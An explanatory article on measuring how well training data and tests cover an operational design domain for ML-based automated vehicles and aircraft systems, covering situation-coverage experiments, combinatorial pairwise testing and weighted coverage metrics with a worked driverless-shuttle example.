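# Measuring how well data and tests cover an operational design domain

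## What is an operational design domain, and what does it mean to cover it?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the developers of an automated system intend it to work. For a driverless car, it might include certain types of road, certain kinds of weather and daylight hours. For an aircraft's collision-avoidance system, it might be a range of altitudes. Developers usually write the domain down early in a project, and engineers, testers and eventually the regulator all work from that description.

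Many of these systems now rely on machine learning, so their software learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. An engineer cannot read the code and work out how such software will behave on a foggy evening. Much of the evidence has to come from the training examples, recorded driving or flying, and tests. Coverage metrics measure how much of the domain that evidence reaches. They are easy to misread, partly because people use "coverage" for several different quantities.

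### The conditions a system is built for

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from the car industry. The engineers' association SAE International maintains the standard vocabulary for driving automation, *J3016* (2021), which defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions can include restrictions of environment, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. The standard's examples include a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph, and a truck that carries parts by day from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, along one prescribed route. ISO and SAE International (2021) published a technically equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving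 automation systems*.

Each feature has its own domain, so one car can have several, such as one for its motorway assistant and another for its parking function. The boundary of a domain can also be unclear. J3016 describes a highway feature that requires clearly visible lane lines. When the lines fade for a short stretch, the feature compensates by other means, such as a digital map, and keeps driving. When they disappear for longer, it asks the human to take over. Anyone who later sorts recordings into "inside" and "outside" the domain has to decide where the short stretch belongs.

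Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024), uses an operational domain for the whole system and a more detailed ODD for the component that contains the machine-learning model. EASA added the ODD for the component because a description of the whole system lacks the detail needed to select data and train a model.

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, work at that finer level. They study two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one for horizontal and one for vertical manoeuvres, using data from simulated near-collisions in the air. Their ODD defines the input space of a neural network, meaning the combinations of numbers the network may receive. In road vehicles, a condition such as rain is not a direct input. A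 camera records pixels, so someone has to label a recording as rainy before anyone can count it. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, say that road developers build their ODDs around scenarios, and propose building aeronautical ones around parameters and categories of data instead.

### Attributes, cells and a driverless shuttle

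An ODD description lists attributes, each of which is a condition, such as rainfall or road type, with its allowed values or range. ISO's *Road Vehicles* standard on specifying an ODD sets requirements for arranging these conditions in a hierarchy. It applies mainly to vehicles that drive themselves within limits, because a vehicle at the highest level of automation has an unlimited ODD. It is hard to see what covering a share of an unlimited domain would mean.

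The attributes also constrain one another. A car's smallest turning radius, for example, depends on its speed. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) calls the parameters and their ranges the taxonomy of an ODD, and the relations among them its ontology. Experts can often write down the ranges fairly easily, but the relations are much harder, especially where they depend on something as complicated as weather.

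A small driverless shuttle makes a manageable example. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper 2*, from a standards association, describes the ODD of such low-speed vehicles as one that may include urban areas with predefined routes, pedestrians and cyclists. Suppose the developers of one shuttle settle on six attributes:

| Attribute | Values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | clear, rain, fog, snow | 4 |
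| Light | daylight, twilight, darkness | 3 |
| Road type | residential street, main road, junction, shared pedestrian zone | 4 |
| Speed band | 0–10, 10–20, 20–30, 30–40 km/h | 4 |
| Other road users (the nearest one) | none, pedestrian, cyclist, car, heavy vehicle | 5 |
| Road surface | dry, wet, icy | 3 |

Speed is continuous, so the developers have divided its range into intervals, or bins. A cell is a combination of values, one from each attribute. For example, rain, darkness, a junction, 10–20 km/h, a cyclist and a wet surface make up one cell. There are 4 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 5 × 3 = 2,880 cells, and adding one more yes-or-no attribute would double that number.

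Some of those cells may never occur. If the developers judge that rain on a dry surface is impossible, they remove 3 × 4 × 4 × 5 = 240 cells and keep 2,640. This changes every percentage they report afterwards, even though the shuttle and its data are the same. The example keeps all 2,880 cells.

### Training, validation and test data

Developers of a machine-learning system divide their data into training, validation and test sets. Under EASA's definitions, the training data establish the model's behaviour. Developers use the validation data to tune settings that training does not fix, such as the number of layers in a neural network. They use the test data, which must be independent of the training data, to assess the model's performance. For safety-related uses, EASA wants the test set to share no data points with the other two. Its glossary adds that independent sets should also have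 some statistical independence. This matters for video, where neighbouring frames are separate data points but almost the same picture.

A test set can also lose its independence. EASA points out that developers may need a new test set if a bad test result leads them to change the data or the training.

Coverage therefore needs separate figures for the training data and the test data. Suppose the shuttle's training data contain half of the 2,880 cells and its test data contain the other half. Together they cover every cell, but the developers have tested the shuttle only in cells missing from its training data.

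### Is it there, is it there often enough, and does the shuttle cope?

Completeness means that no relevant part of the domain is missing from the data or tests. EASA calls a data set complete if it sufficiently covers the entire space of the ODD, and leaves the project's data requirements to define "sufficiently". Coverage is the share of a stated list of items, such as cells, that the data or tests contain at least once, and people use it as evidence of completeness. If the shuttle's test data contain 720 of the 2,880 cells, cell coverage is 25%.

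Full coverage means completeness only if the list of conditions leaves nothing out. Christensen and colleagues observe that the ODD descriptions of complex real-world systems are often incomplete. The shuttle's table has no entry for low sun shining into the camera or for roadworks, so the developers could fill all 2,880 cells without noticing that these conditions are missing.

Data are representative when conditions occur in them in the same proportions as in use. The operational profile gives those proportions as the probability of each condition, or combination of conditions, when the system is in service. Stefani and colleagues use a slightly different reference, the distribution prescribed for each parameter. They take it from real-world data where such data exist, and otherwise, in order of preference, from reference simulations, a physically plausible assumption, or expert knowledge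 or existing standards. A data set can therefore match the prescribed distribution closely and still misrepresent actual use, if that distribution was a poor guess.

The proportions matter because they alter test results. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a system that correctly identifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester picks 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another picks 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has roughly three dogs for every four cats, so on randomly taken photographs the system would be right about 90.7% of the time. Both testers included both animals and calculated accuracy correctly.

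Wiesbrock concludes that tests of such systems must be both complete and representative. His example suggests, however, that unrepresentative tests are easier to fix than incomplete ones. As he notes, either tester could have reached 90.7% by weighting the results by the true ratio of the animals. A tester who had photographed only cats could not have done this, because they would have no results for dogs. Testers can correct wrong proportions afterwards if they know the operational profile and have enough tests of each kind, but they need new data to cover a missing condition.

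Performance is whether the system behaves correctly under the conditions in question, and neither completeness nor representativeness establishes it. A test in which the shuttle hits a cyclist covers its cell just as well as one in which it stops in time. Guidance from the University of York lists safe operation within the defined conditions as a separate thing to demonstrate, and adds that developers who cannot demonstrate it may have to restrict the conditions further. If the shuttle's developers exclude snow, the domain shrinks to 2,160 cells, and coverage may well rise because the hardest and emptiest cells are gone. This is a legitimate way to make a vehicle safer, provided the shuttle does not run when it snows.

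Completeness and representativeness also conflict when developers collect data. A set with equal numbers of recordings in every cell is complete, but it is unrepresentative unless all cells are equally likely in service. A set that mirrors service will have little or no data for rare conditions. Stefani and colleagues handle this with a loop that checks the proportions first and then the combinations, because adding data to correct the proportions changes the mix of combinations. Adding rare combinations also changes the proportions, so developers may have to go through the loop more than once.

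### Why miles driven do not answer the question

Companies that test automated vehicles often cite the distance they have driven. Suppose the shuttle has driven 100,000 kilometres, all in clear weather, in daylight and on dry roads. Three attributes have each taken only one value, so the shuttle can have met at most 4 × 4 × 5 = 80 of the 2,880 cells, or 2.8%. Another 100,000 kilometres under the same conditions would not raise that maximum.

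De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, give a more general reason, taken from earlier work by Alexander and colleagues. A coverage metric should yield a percentage, and 100% should be achievable in practice. Distance can't be expressed as a percentage because it has no upper limit, and neither can the number of failures found, because the total is unknown.

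Distance driven is still useful, because driving the real routes at the real hours samples the operational profile, and the failure rate is evidence about performance. But this is a slow way to reach rare conditions. If a cell occurs in one of every 100,000 minutes of service, and minutes are independent, a representative record of 10,000 minutes (about 167 hours) has roughly a 90% chance of not containing it.

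### A percentage of what?

A coverage figure has no meaning until its author states what it counts. The shuttle's six attributes have 4 + 3 + 4 + 4 + 5 + 3 = 23 values in total. Five well-chosen recordings can include all 23, because no attribute has more than five values. Those recordings cover 100% of the values but only 5 of the 2,880 cells, or 0.17%.

De Gelder and colleagues show the same effect on real traffic. They used drone recordings of more than 40,000 kilometres of driving at six places on German motorways, and extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as another vehicle cutting in. They then attached 18 tags to the scenarios, for the type, position, relative speed and movements of the surrounding vehicles. One of their metrics counts, for every pairing of a tag L with a category C, the number N(L, C) of scenarios that have both, and stops counting at a chosen number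 n:

Coverage(n) = sum over all pairings of min(n, N(L, C)) ÷ (n × number of tags × number of categories)

With n = 1, this is the share of pairings that occur at least once. A higher n requires repeated examples of each pairing. In the recordings, the share was 100% at n = 10 for every set of tags counted. At n = 100 it was 100% for only some sets, and it fell further for larger n.

None of the 18 tags concerns weather, light or road surface, so a score of 100% does not measure coverage of those conditions. The same 40,000 kilometres would cover none of the shuttle's 2,880 cells, because its four road types do not include a motorway.

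Another of their metrics measures the share of all instants in the recordings that fall within at least one scenario. The same data scored about 75%. In the remaining quarter of the time, either no surrounding vehicle was doing anything that the ten categories describe or there was no other vehicle at all. De Gelder and colleagues note that adding a category for a vehicle with nobody ahead of it would raise the score to 100% without any new driving.

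## Does choosing tests by the situations they cover find more faults?

If developers can raise a coverage figure by editing the list it is measured against, they need a reason to prefer one list to another. A natural reason would be that tests chosen from a good list find more faults. Researchers at the University of York have looked for this effect in simulated cars and have so far found little of it.

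Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015) proposed this approach in *Situation coverage* out of concern about robots that work without human supervision. Situation coverage is counted over the external situations a robot or vehicle meets, including terrain, weather, other road users and combinations of these, rather than over its code or requirements.

### The courier robot and the snow

One of their examples is a courier robot driving through a city on a cold day. Cars crash ahead of it, so it steers off the road and adjusts its driving for grass. But the grass is covered in snow, and the robot has no concept of snow. Its wheels lock and it slides towards a group of children with a sledge.

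Alexander and colleagues argue that several established ways of deciding when software has been tested enough could each miss this fault. Code coverage is the share of the software's parts, such as its lines or branches, that the tests have run. If the software distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather, testers can run every branch and never try snow, because no branch deals with it. Requirements coverage has the same gap if nobody wrote a requirement about snow. Such tests check whether the robot meets its specification, which in this case is wrong.

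They use "scenario coverage" to mean running a representative set of scripted sequences of events. They expect testers to write fairly few scripts and vary them only a little, but a robot often gets into trouble after events stop following the script.

A list of situations can omit snow too. They argue that this is less likely, because someone listing types of terrain approaches the problem differently from the programmer and so is more likely to make different mistakes. That is plausible but not guaranteed. For example, the shuttle's table in the previous section had no entry for low sun.

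### What the map contains and what the vehicle meets

Alexander and colleagues use road junctions as an example. If roads can leave a junction in four compass directions, there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible shapes, counting dead ends. They also consider four types of road user: car, bicycle, heavy goods vehicle and pedestrian. Requiring each shape and each type to appear in at least one test gives 15 + 4 = 19 cases to cover, while requiring every type at every shape gives 15 × 4 = 60.

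Macro coverage is based on what the map or mission contains. If the map has a T-junction and a lorry on it, lorries at T-junctions count as covered, even if the lorry spends the whole run on the other side of town. Micro coverage is based on the interactions that occur during the run, so the car has to meet the lorry at the T-junction.

Micro coverage is stronger evidence, but it is harder to achieve because testers set only the starting conditions and must predict what will follow. They also need software that recognises an interaction when it happens. Alexander and colleagues suggest counting an interaction when the vehicle must act to avoid breaking a traffic rule, but admit that a detector for this could be hard to build.

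Even micro coverage can miss the fault it is meant to catch. Suppose a driverless car times its turn to fit with a lorry's, without allowing for the lorry's extra turning time or the swing of its rear end. The fault appears only if the two vehicles arrive from particular directions at particular moments, and the 60 boxes record neither. Alexander and colleagues concede that testers could fill every box without running the dangerous case. They claim only that filling the boxes makes testers run cases with some of the right properties.

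### One test standing for many

One test is enough to count a whole cell as covered, so every coverage criterion relies on what Alexander and colleagues call a uniformity hypothesis, the assumption that a system behaves the same way, or fails the same way, throughout a cell. For the shuttle, one test with a cyclist at a wet, dark junction in the rain has to represent all such cyclists, with or without lights, coming from the left or the right.

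Suppose the shuttle's developers run 2,880 tests, one in each cell, and the shuttle has a fault that appears in only one cell. If the hypothesis holds, the fault appears in every test in that cell, so the developers are certain to find it. If they instead drew 2,880 tests at random, with every cell equally likely, their probability of finding it would be 1 − (1 − 1/2,880)^2,880, or about 63%.

Now suppose the fault appears in only a tenth of the possible tests in that cell. One test per cell has a 10% chance of finding it, and random testing has about a 9.5% chance. Full coverage has lost nearly all its advantage, although the coverage figure is still 100%.

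Alexander and colleagues say that a coverage metric is of little value without a theory behind it, because testers need some reason to believe that the system behaves in nearly the same way across the situations they have grouped together. That reason could come from experience of what has caused trouble for similar systems, an abstract model of how such robots work, or a systematic breakdown of the environment from the general to the concrete. With such a theory, testers can generalise from the cases they ran to the ones they didn't.

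### The precedent in aviation

Aviation already relies on a coverage metric where lives are at stake. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for the most critical programs. Testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "brake if there is an obstacle and the vehicle is moving", three tests are enough: an obstacle while moving, an obstacle while stopped, and no obstacle while moving.

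Alexander and colleagues call the explicit rationale for trusting MC/DC in this role "extremely flimsy". They cite, among others, Baker and Habli, who used deliberately altered programs to expose weaknesses in test sets that complied with the previous version of the standard. Alexander and colleagues still think the requirement is justifiable, because MC/DC is one part of a broader safety effort, and they want situation coverage to have the same modest status. This is a reasonable defence of keeping the metric, but it does not establish how much confidence a score of 100% should add.

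They also criticise how people use code coverage. When engineers write tests by hand and then measure coverage, a gap can point to something they forgot. But a computer that generates tests only to raise coverage tends to produce tests that meet the criterion and do little else. For example, a generator could fill the shuttle's cell for cyclists at wet junctions with a stationary cyclist 50 metres away.

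Alexander and colleagues think situation coverage is especially prone to this problem because it doesn't define when a single test is thorough enough. A test of a requirement, by contrast, must at least trigger the requirement. As a partial remedy, they suggest filling each box perhaps ten times, with different random details each time, and using several criteria together.

They also suggested evaluating situation coverage by fault seeding, which means putting known faults into a robot's software and seeing how many the tests reveal. They expected such studies to show that situation coverage was a cost-effective way to find faults.

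### Seven faults in a simple simulated car

Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, tested whether choosing tests by the situations they cover finds more faults. Their car had to reach a target on a small road map with T-junctions, dead ends, parked cars and moving traffic. They described each map by the distances from the target to the previous junction, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the car's start to the target. They divided each distance into six levels, which gave 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 cells.

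Their coverage-guided method generated 20,000 random maps and simulated only those that fell into an empty cell. The comparison method had the same computing time and simulated every random map it generated. Both methods ran each simulated map once with each of seven seeded faults, and the researchers repeated the whole process five times. The faults included steering points placed slightly off course, a halved range for detecting road markings, and a failure to look in the right direction while overtaking.

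| Average result | Coverage-guided | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Cells filled, out of 216 | about 170 (80%) | about 78 (36%) |
| Seeded faults found by the whole set of maps | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Maps that revealed all seven faults | about 27% | about 20% |
| Faults revealed per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |

Coverage-guided testing more than doubled coverage but did not change the number of faults found. Hawkins and Alexander describe the advantage of the guided runs as very slight and not practically significant. More than half of the gap in faults per map came from the two overtaking faults, which the guided runs exposed about 16 percentage points more often. They think this is because the guided maps had longer routes, which gave the car more chances to overtake. If so, a tester who asked for long routes might have gained as much.

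They also varied the effort, producing sets of maps that covered between 38% and 68% of the cells, and compared coverage with the percentage of runs that found a fault. The correlation was weak (r² = 0.17). This is weaker evidence against situation coverage than it looks, because the percentage is a rate per test, and tests in new cells can reveal a new fault without raising that rate.

The bigger problem was that the car had an accident in about a third of runs even with no seeded faults. Hawkins and Alexander seeded 20 faults but used only the seven that were easy enough to detect above this background. Some of their detections may also be false, because they counted a fault as found if its code ran and any accident followed.

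### Two attempts at a junction in CARLA

In *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Tahir and Alexander (2021) used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with realistic camera images. Their car used a neural network to spot one other vehicle at a T-junction and braked if that vehicle came too close. They defined situations by 12 combinations of the two vehicles' routes and by eight conditions, such as fog, rain and road friction, each divided into six bins. Their method counted how often it had used each bin and was more likely to select the less-used ones.

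Each method ran 100 times without seeded faults and 100 times with each of three faults seeded in the car's detection settings. A failure was any collision with the other vehicle.

| Seeded fault | Normal setting | Faulty setting | Failures in 100 runs, random | Failures in 100 runs, coverage-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30 | 30 |
| Network must be surer before the car reacts (probability) | 0.70 | 0.95 | 69 | 58 |
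| Car reacts only to vehicles near the centre of the image (share of its width) | 0.02–0.98 | 0.3–0.6 | 54 | 51 |
| Car reacts only at close range (metres) | 2.5 | 1 | 40 | 37 |

After subtracting the 30 background failures, Tahir and Alexander attribute 39, 24 and 10 failures to the faults under random testing, and 28, 21 and 7 under situation coverage. They call the two methods more or less the same. Random testing produced more of these failures each time, but the samples are small. If the methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the first one, 69 against 58 before the subtraction, about one time in ten.

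They claim instead that testing situations evenly gives more reliable failure rates for each one. Random generation tried some routes so rarely that a few had a failure rate of 100%. Spreading the tests helps, but 100 runs over 12 route combinations gives only about eight runs each. A combination with a true failure rate of 30% can easily show one failure or four in eight runs.

Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, suspected that these faults had been too easy to find. They repeated the experiment with milder ones: a required probability of 0.80, a central zone of 0.2–0.8 and a range of 1.5 metres. They expected situation coverage to do better than random testing on these, but random testing revealed faults better overall, and the two methods were comparable on the central-zone fault. With the close-range fault,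 the coverage-based runs had 27 failures, fewer than with no fault, which is a sign that the fault's effect was lost in the noise.

### A robot arm and a drone in a mine

Other York studies applied the idea beyond cars, but most could not show whether it finds more faults. Lesage and Alexander (2021), in *SASSI*, simulated a robot arm moving between a workbench and a welder near a human operator. They compared six ways of searching for the hazards and unsafe actions listed in a safety analysis, one of them random, with 1,000 runs each. All six triggered every item on the list, with almost identical coverage of the conditions behind those items.

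Proma and Alexander seeded no faults, so this experiment measured how often known hazards occurred. They admit that their set-up was too prone to hazards for a fair comparison. They add that safety problems, not coverage, guided most of the search, which makes it hard to argue from the results that the testing was thorough.

The study did find gaps in the safety analysis. In some runs the operator collided with a stationary arm, and the analysis had listed no unsafe action that would lead to this. In others the arm reached outside its cell and hit the operator. Finding these gaps is close to the benefit Alexander and colleagues had hoped for, which was showing that the requirements themselves are wrong. Random testing could have provided this benefit as well.

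In *SCALOFT*, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) tested a simulated drone surveying a mine. They combined five yes-or-no conditions, such as whether there was an obstacle on the path or whether it was totally dark, to get 2⁵ = 32 situations. They seeded three faults: a three-second delay in detecting a person, a false collision alarm every 20 seconds, and a looser definition of having reached a waypoint. Each fault led to a violation of a safety requirement. The experiment did not compare the approach with any other, so it shows that the approach can work on a drone but not that it works better than the alternatives. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, 2025) is also a demonstration. It combines a grid of situations with test data to build a probabilistic model of an industrial vehicle, then checks safety properties against the model.

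In October 2026, Proma's *Targeting the Right Situations* reported a much larger effect using a different method. Proma made five faulty versions of the mine drone's flight software and tested each one ten times with each of two kinds of situations. Tests in randomly drawn situations detected the fault in 12 of 50 runs (24%). Tests in situations that experts' rules scored as high-risk, such as dark and narrow tunnels, detected it in 48 of 50 (96%).

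This result supports aiming tests at dangerous situations rather than covering the domain, since the method deliberately leaves most of the domain untested. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because Proma gives no failure rate for the unaltered software in the same high-risk situations. The 2025 study describes no seeded fault in one run where the drone flew into a bar in total darkness, so some of the 48 detections may be failures that would have happened without the seeded faults. Tahir and Alexander subtracted background failures for this reason.

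### What the null results can mean

The simplest explanation is that random testing was already good enough for systems this small and this faulty. In the 2019 experiment, about one random map in five revealed all seven faults. Twenty-one random maps would have a 99% chance of including at least one that did, and the random method simulated 218. No method could have found more than all seven. Hawkins and Alexander conclude that situation coverage will probably help with complex, mature software, where faults are rarer and depend on several conditions at once, but this is still a conjecture. Proma and Alexander's milder faults were a step towards such software, but their car still had the crude software that produced the background failures.

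Mature software would not fully settle the question, because a random generator that copies real use would mostly miss situations that are rare in real use. Alexander and colleagues agree, but reply that testers will misjudge how rare situations are. They might therefore want an estimate of one in a hundred million before treating a situation as safely below a one-in-a-million target.

The researchers may also have chosen the wrong situations. Hawkins and Alexander picked their three distances mostly because they were easy to define and program. Many very different maps fit into the same cell, so there is little reason to expect uniform behaviour within a cell, and the arithmetic for the shuttle shows what happens without it. Tahir and Alexander had a better reason to study junctions, which have high accident rates, but some of their conditions seem to have hardly mattered. The failure rate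 did not rise as the road became more slippery, so spreading tests evenly over friction was unlikely to reveal much.

Their method also balanced each condition separately. The 12 route combinations and eight conditions with six bins each make 12 × 6⁸, or about 20 million, cells, and 100 runs can fill at most 100 of them. But 100 uniformly random runs would almost certainly include every individual bin at least once. Both methods would therefore have covered nearly all the individual values and almost none of the full combinations, so similar results are unsurprising. A possible compromise is to test combinations of a few conditions at a time.

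The remaining possibility is that the criterion itself does not work. *From Particles to Perils* (2026), a paper on generating hazardous driving scenarios, gives the usual argument for spacing tests evenly, which is that a test is then more likely to land in a region of failures shaped like a strip or a block. If failures are instead scattered as isolated points, even spacing helps little. The York experiments do not establish which pattern of failures their simulated cars had, so they can't rule this explanation out.

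These experiments count against one use of situation coverage, generating tests for a small simulated system with frequent faults. The evidence is more credible because it comes from the group that proposed the idea and expected it to succeed. But Alexander and colleagues thought the metric would perhaps be most valuable as an additional check on tests designed in another way, and none of these experiments tried that.

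## How many combinations of conditions do the tests have to include?

Filling all 2,880 of the shuttle's cells takes at least 2,880 tests, and few developers can run that many on a real road. Testers of ordinary software have long used a less demanding target, in which every combination of any two conditions, or any three, must appear in at least one test while the other conditions vary.

The measure is t-way coverage, the share of all value combinations of any t attributes that appear in at least one test. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, write it as

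Coverage(t) = |Dₜ| ÷ |Uₜ|

where Uₜ is the set of valid combinations of t values and Dₜ is the set of those that occur in the data. With t = 2, testers call it pairwise coverage. A covering array is a list of tests that reaches 100%.

Fewer tests are needed because each test contains many combinations. A shuttle test fixes six attributes, so it contains 15 pairs of values and 20 triples.

| Conditions combined (t) | Combinations to cover | Tests needed, at least | Share of the 2,880 cells |
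|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 5 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 219 | 20 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 1,105 | 80 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 3,116 | 320 | 11% |
| 5 | 4,656 | 960 | 33% |
| 6 | 2,880 | 2,880 | 100% |

The minimum number of tests depends on the attributes with the most values. Five kinds of road user and four kinds of weather make 20 pairs, and each test can include only one of these pairs, so covering every pair takes at least 20 tests. If a third attribute also has four values, covering every triple takes at least 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 tests.

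### Building a pairwise array for the shuttle

The first four tests have no other road user nearby. The first is in clear weather on a residential street, at 0–10 km/h, in daylight, on a wet surface. All 15 of its pairs are new. The second changes every condition except the road user (rain, main road, 10–20 km/h, twilight, dry surface) and adds another 15. The third has fog, a junction, 20–30 km/h, darkness and a dry surface. It adds only 14 because the second test already paired no road user with a dry surface. The fourth, in snow, also adds 14, so the four tests cover 58 of the 219 pairs.

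The pedestrian tests use the same road types and speeds with different weather, and the tests for the other road users follow the same pattern. Each box below is one test.

| Nearest road user | Clear | Rain | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | residential, 0–10, daylight, wet | main road, 10–20, twilight, dry | junction, 20–30, darkness, dry | shared zone, 30–40, daylight, icy |
| Pedestrian | main road, 20–30, twilight, icy | residential, 30–40, darkness, wet | shared zone, 0–10, twilight, dry | junction, 10–20, daylight, wet |
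| Cyclist | junction, 30–40, twilight, dry | shared zone, 20–30, daylight, wet | residential, 10–20, darkness, icy | main road, 0–10, darkness, dry |
| Car | shared zone, 10–20, darkness, dry | junction, 0–10, daylight, icy | main road, 30–40, daylight, wet | residential, 20–30, twilight, dry |
| Heavy vehicle | main road, 30–40, daylight, dry | residential, 10–20, twilight, wet | junction, 0–10, darkness, icy | shared zone, 20–30, twilight, icy |

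These 20 tests contain all 219 pairs, so the minimum is achievable. One of the tests has rain on a dry road. If the developers rule that pair out as impossible, 218 remain, and the 20 tests still cover all of them after that test's surface is changed to wet.

The array covers triples less completely. It includes at most 400 of the 1,105, and a cyclist in the rain in darkness isn't one of them. If the shuttle fails only in that combination, all 20 tests can pass.

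Random testing compares better with the array than the table suggests. If every value is equally likely, 20 random tests would contain an average of about 163 of the 219 pairs (75%), and 100 would miss an average of about half a pair. The array therefore saves the most money when each test is expensive, as on a track with a real vehicle. The high coverage of random tests may also help explain the results of Tahir and Alexander's junction experiment, where 100 uniformly random runs would contain about 87% of the 1,584 pairs formed by the route combinations and binned conditions.

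The phrase "pairwise coverage" also has two meanings. Kuhn (2023), in *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes four tests of a program with four yes-or-no inputs. The tests contain 19 of the 24 possible pairs of values, so coverage in the first sense is 79%. Coverage in the second sense is 33%, because only two of the six pairs of inputs have all four of their value combinations tested. Simos, Kleine and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing*, call this stricter measure simple t-way combination coverage. The first five tests in the shuttle's array have 33% coverage on the looser measure and 0% on the stricter one.

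### The evidence that few conditions matter

Pairwise testing makes sense only if most failures depend on one or two conditions. For example, a failure that occurs whenever pressure is below 10 depends on one condition. If the failure also needs a volume above 300, it depends on two, and a test suite with every pair of values will trigger it. Kuhn and colleagues at NIST studied 15 years of US recall data on medical devices and found that 65% of the software faults involved a single condition and 96% involved no more than two.

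NIST compared these faults with those in other software, including a web browser, a web server, databases and network software. The share of single-factor failures varied widely from system to system. The cumulative shares converged as the number of factors rose, and no failure involved more than six.

That result gives only limited support for a short test list. If developers tested every six-way combination to be safe, the shuttle would need all 2,880 cells, because it has only six attributes. The case for testing only pairs or triples depends on most failures being simple, which becomes less true as software matures. Kuhn reports that software with more testing and more users has fewer single-factor failures left. A developer who has already fixed the simple faults should therefore expect a pairwise suite to expose a smaller share of the remaining faults than the 96% in the recall data.

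These are also failures that somebody noticed and explained, so a fault that needs eight conditions at once might be missing because it occurs too seldom for anyone to have traced it. The number of factors also depends on how the analyst describes the conditions. Low sun in the camera is one factor if the list has an entry for it; otherwise it is a combination of hour, heading and cloud cover.

Some studies have applied the approach to driving software. *Feature-Interaction Sampling for Scenario-based Testing of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* chose scenarios by interaction coverage. This greatly reduced the testing effort without reducing the mutation score, the share of deliberately altered program versions that the tests expose. *ComOpT* (2021) describes a tool that combines conditions into scenarios. Its developers tested Apollo 6, an open-source driving system, with the tool and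 found that the vehicle could not make some simple right turns and sometimes accelerated uncomfortably. They won first place among more than 110 teams in a testing competition. However, an inability to turn right is a fairly obvious failure, and random scenarios might have found it too.

### Does it hold for a neural network?

Kuhn lists this as an open research question, and there are good reasons for doubt.

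In ordinary software, a condition usually matters because the code has a branch that tests for it. Kuhn gives a theorem that relates the combinations tested to the branches run. Let M be the proportion of input combinations that the tests cover, and B the smallest proportion that triggers any one branch. If M + B is greater than 1, the tests run every branch. For example, if each branch runs for at least 30% of the combinations and the tests cover more than 70%, fewer than 30% are left untested, so the tests must run every branch.

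A neural network has no such link, because it runs essentially the same arithmetic on every picture. Its behaviour depends on its trained weights, and a failure may come from many small image features that nobody has listed as attributes. Kuhn cites driving failures that sound like interactions of a few factors: a camera that missed a white truck against a bright sky, and sensors that missed signs and pedestrians because of the car's angle in rain and the direction of the sun. But those are descriptions that people chose after the event, and they do not establish that the system fails every time the same two or three conditions occur together.

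The uniformity hypothesis, the assumption that a system behaves alike throughout a cell, also has to extend far beyond a single cell. In the shuttle's array, only one test contains a cyclist on a wet road, and it stands in for 192 cells, covering every kind of weather, light, road and speed. If the network misses one in ten cyclists on wet roads, and the attributes don't predict which ones, testers need 29 independent tests with such cyclists for a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss. Repeating the whole array 29 times, with the other conditions shuffled each time, would take 580 tests, still only a fifth of the number of cells.

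There is some evidence that combinations matter to networks on average. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in a talk with the same title as the paper by Cody, Lanus and colleagues, report that paper's finding that models were more accurate on test samples whose combinations all appeared in the training data than on samples with some combinations missing. This supports using combinations to predict where a model will be weaker, but a difference in averages doesn't show that one passed test per pair is enough.

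Lanus, Lee and Freeman also studied which conditions to include, using RarePlanes, a collection of satellite images of aircraft. They left values of one condition out of the training data and measured the effect on F1, a score that combines missed and false detections. The effect was statistically clear for the type of landscape (p = 0.0002), the hour of day (p = 0.001) and the image resolution (p = 0.02). It was borderline for the season (p = 0.06) and not clear for the camera's viewing angle (p = 0.37). Including a condition that makes no difference lengthens a pairwise suite without adding assurance, so an experiment like this is worth doing before designing the suite.

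### Requiring more data where it matters

One response to the weakness of a single test is to demand several examples of the important combinations. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose a weighted form of t-way coverage, which they call k-projection coverage. "Projection" means looking at only k of the conditions and ignoring the rest. Experts give each value a weight, and the weights of the values in a combination are multiplied to give the number of data points it needs:

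Coverage = sum over all combinations of min(required, present) ÷ sum over all combinations of required

For the shuttle, suppose pedestrians get a weight of 3, darkness a weight of 2 and everything else a weight of 1. The pair "pedestrian, darkness" then requires six recordings, but the array above supplies only one. The total requirement for pairs rises from 219 to 277. De Gelder and colleagues' scenario metric also stops counting at a chosen number, but uses the same number for every pairing, whereas Cheng and colleagues let it rise with importance. The weights are judgements, so two groups of experts can get different percentages from the same data.

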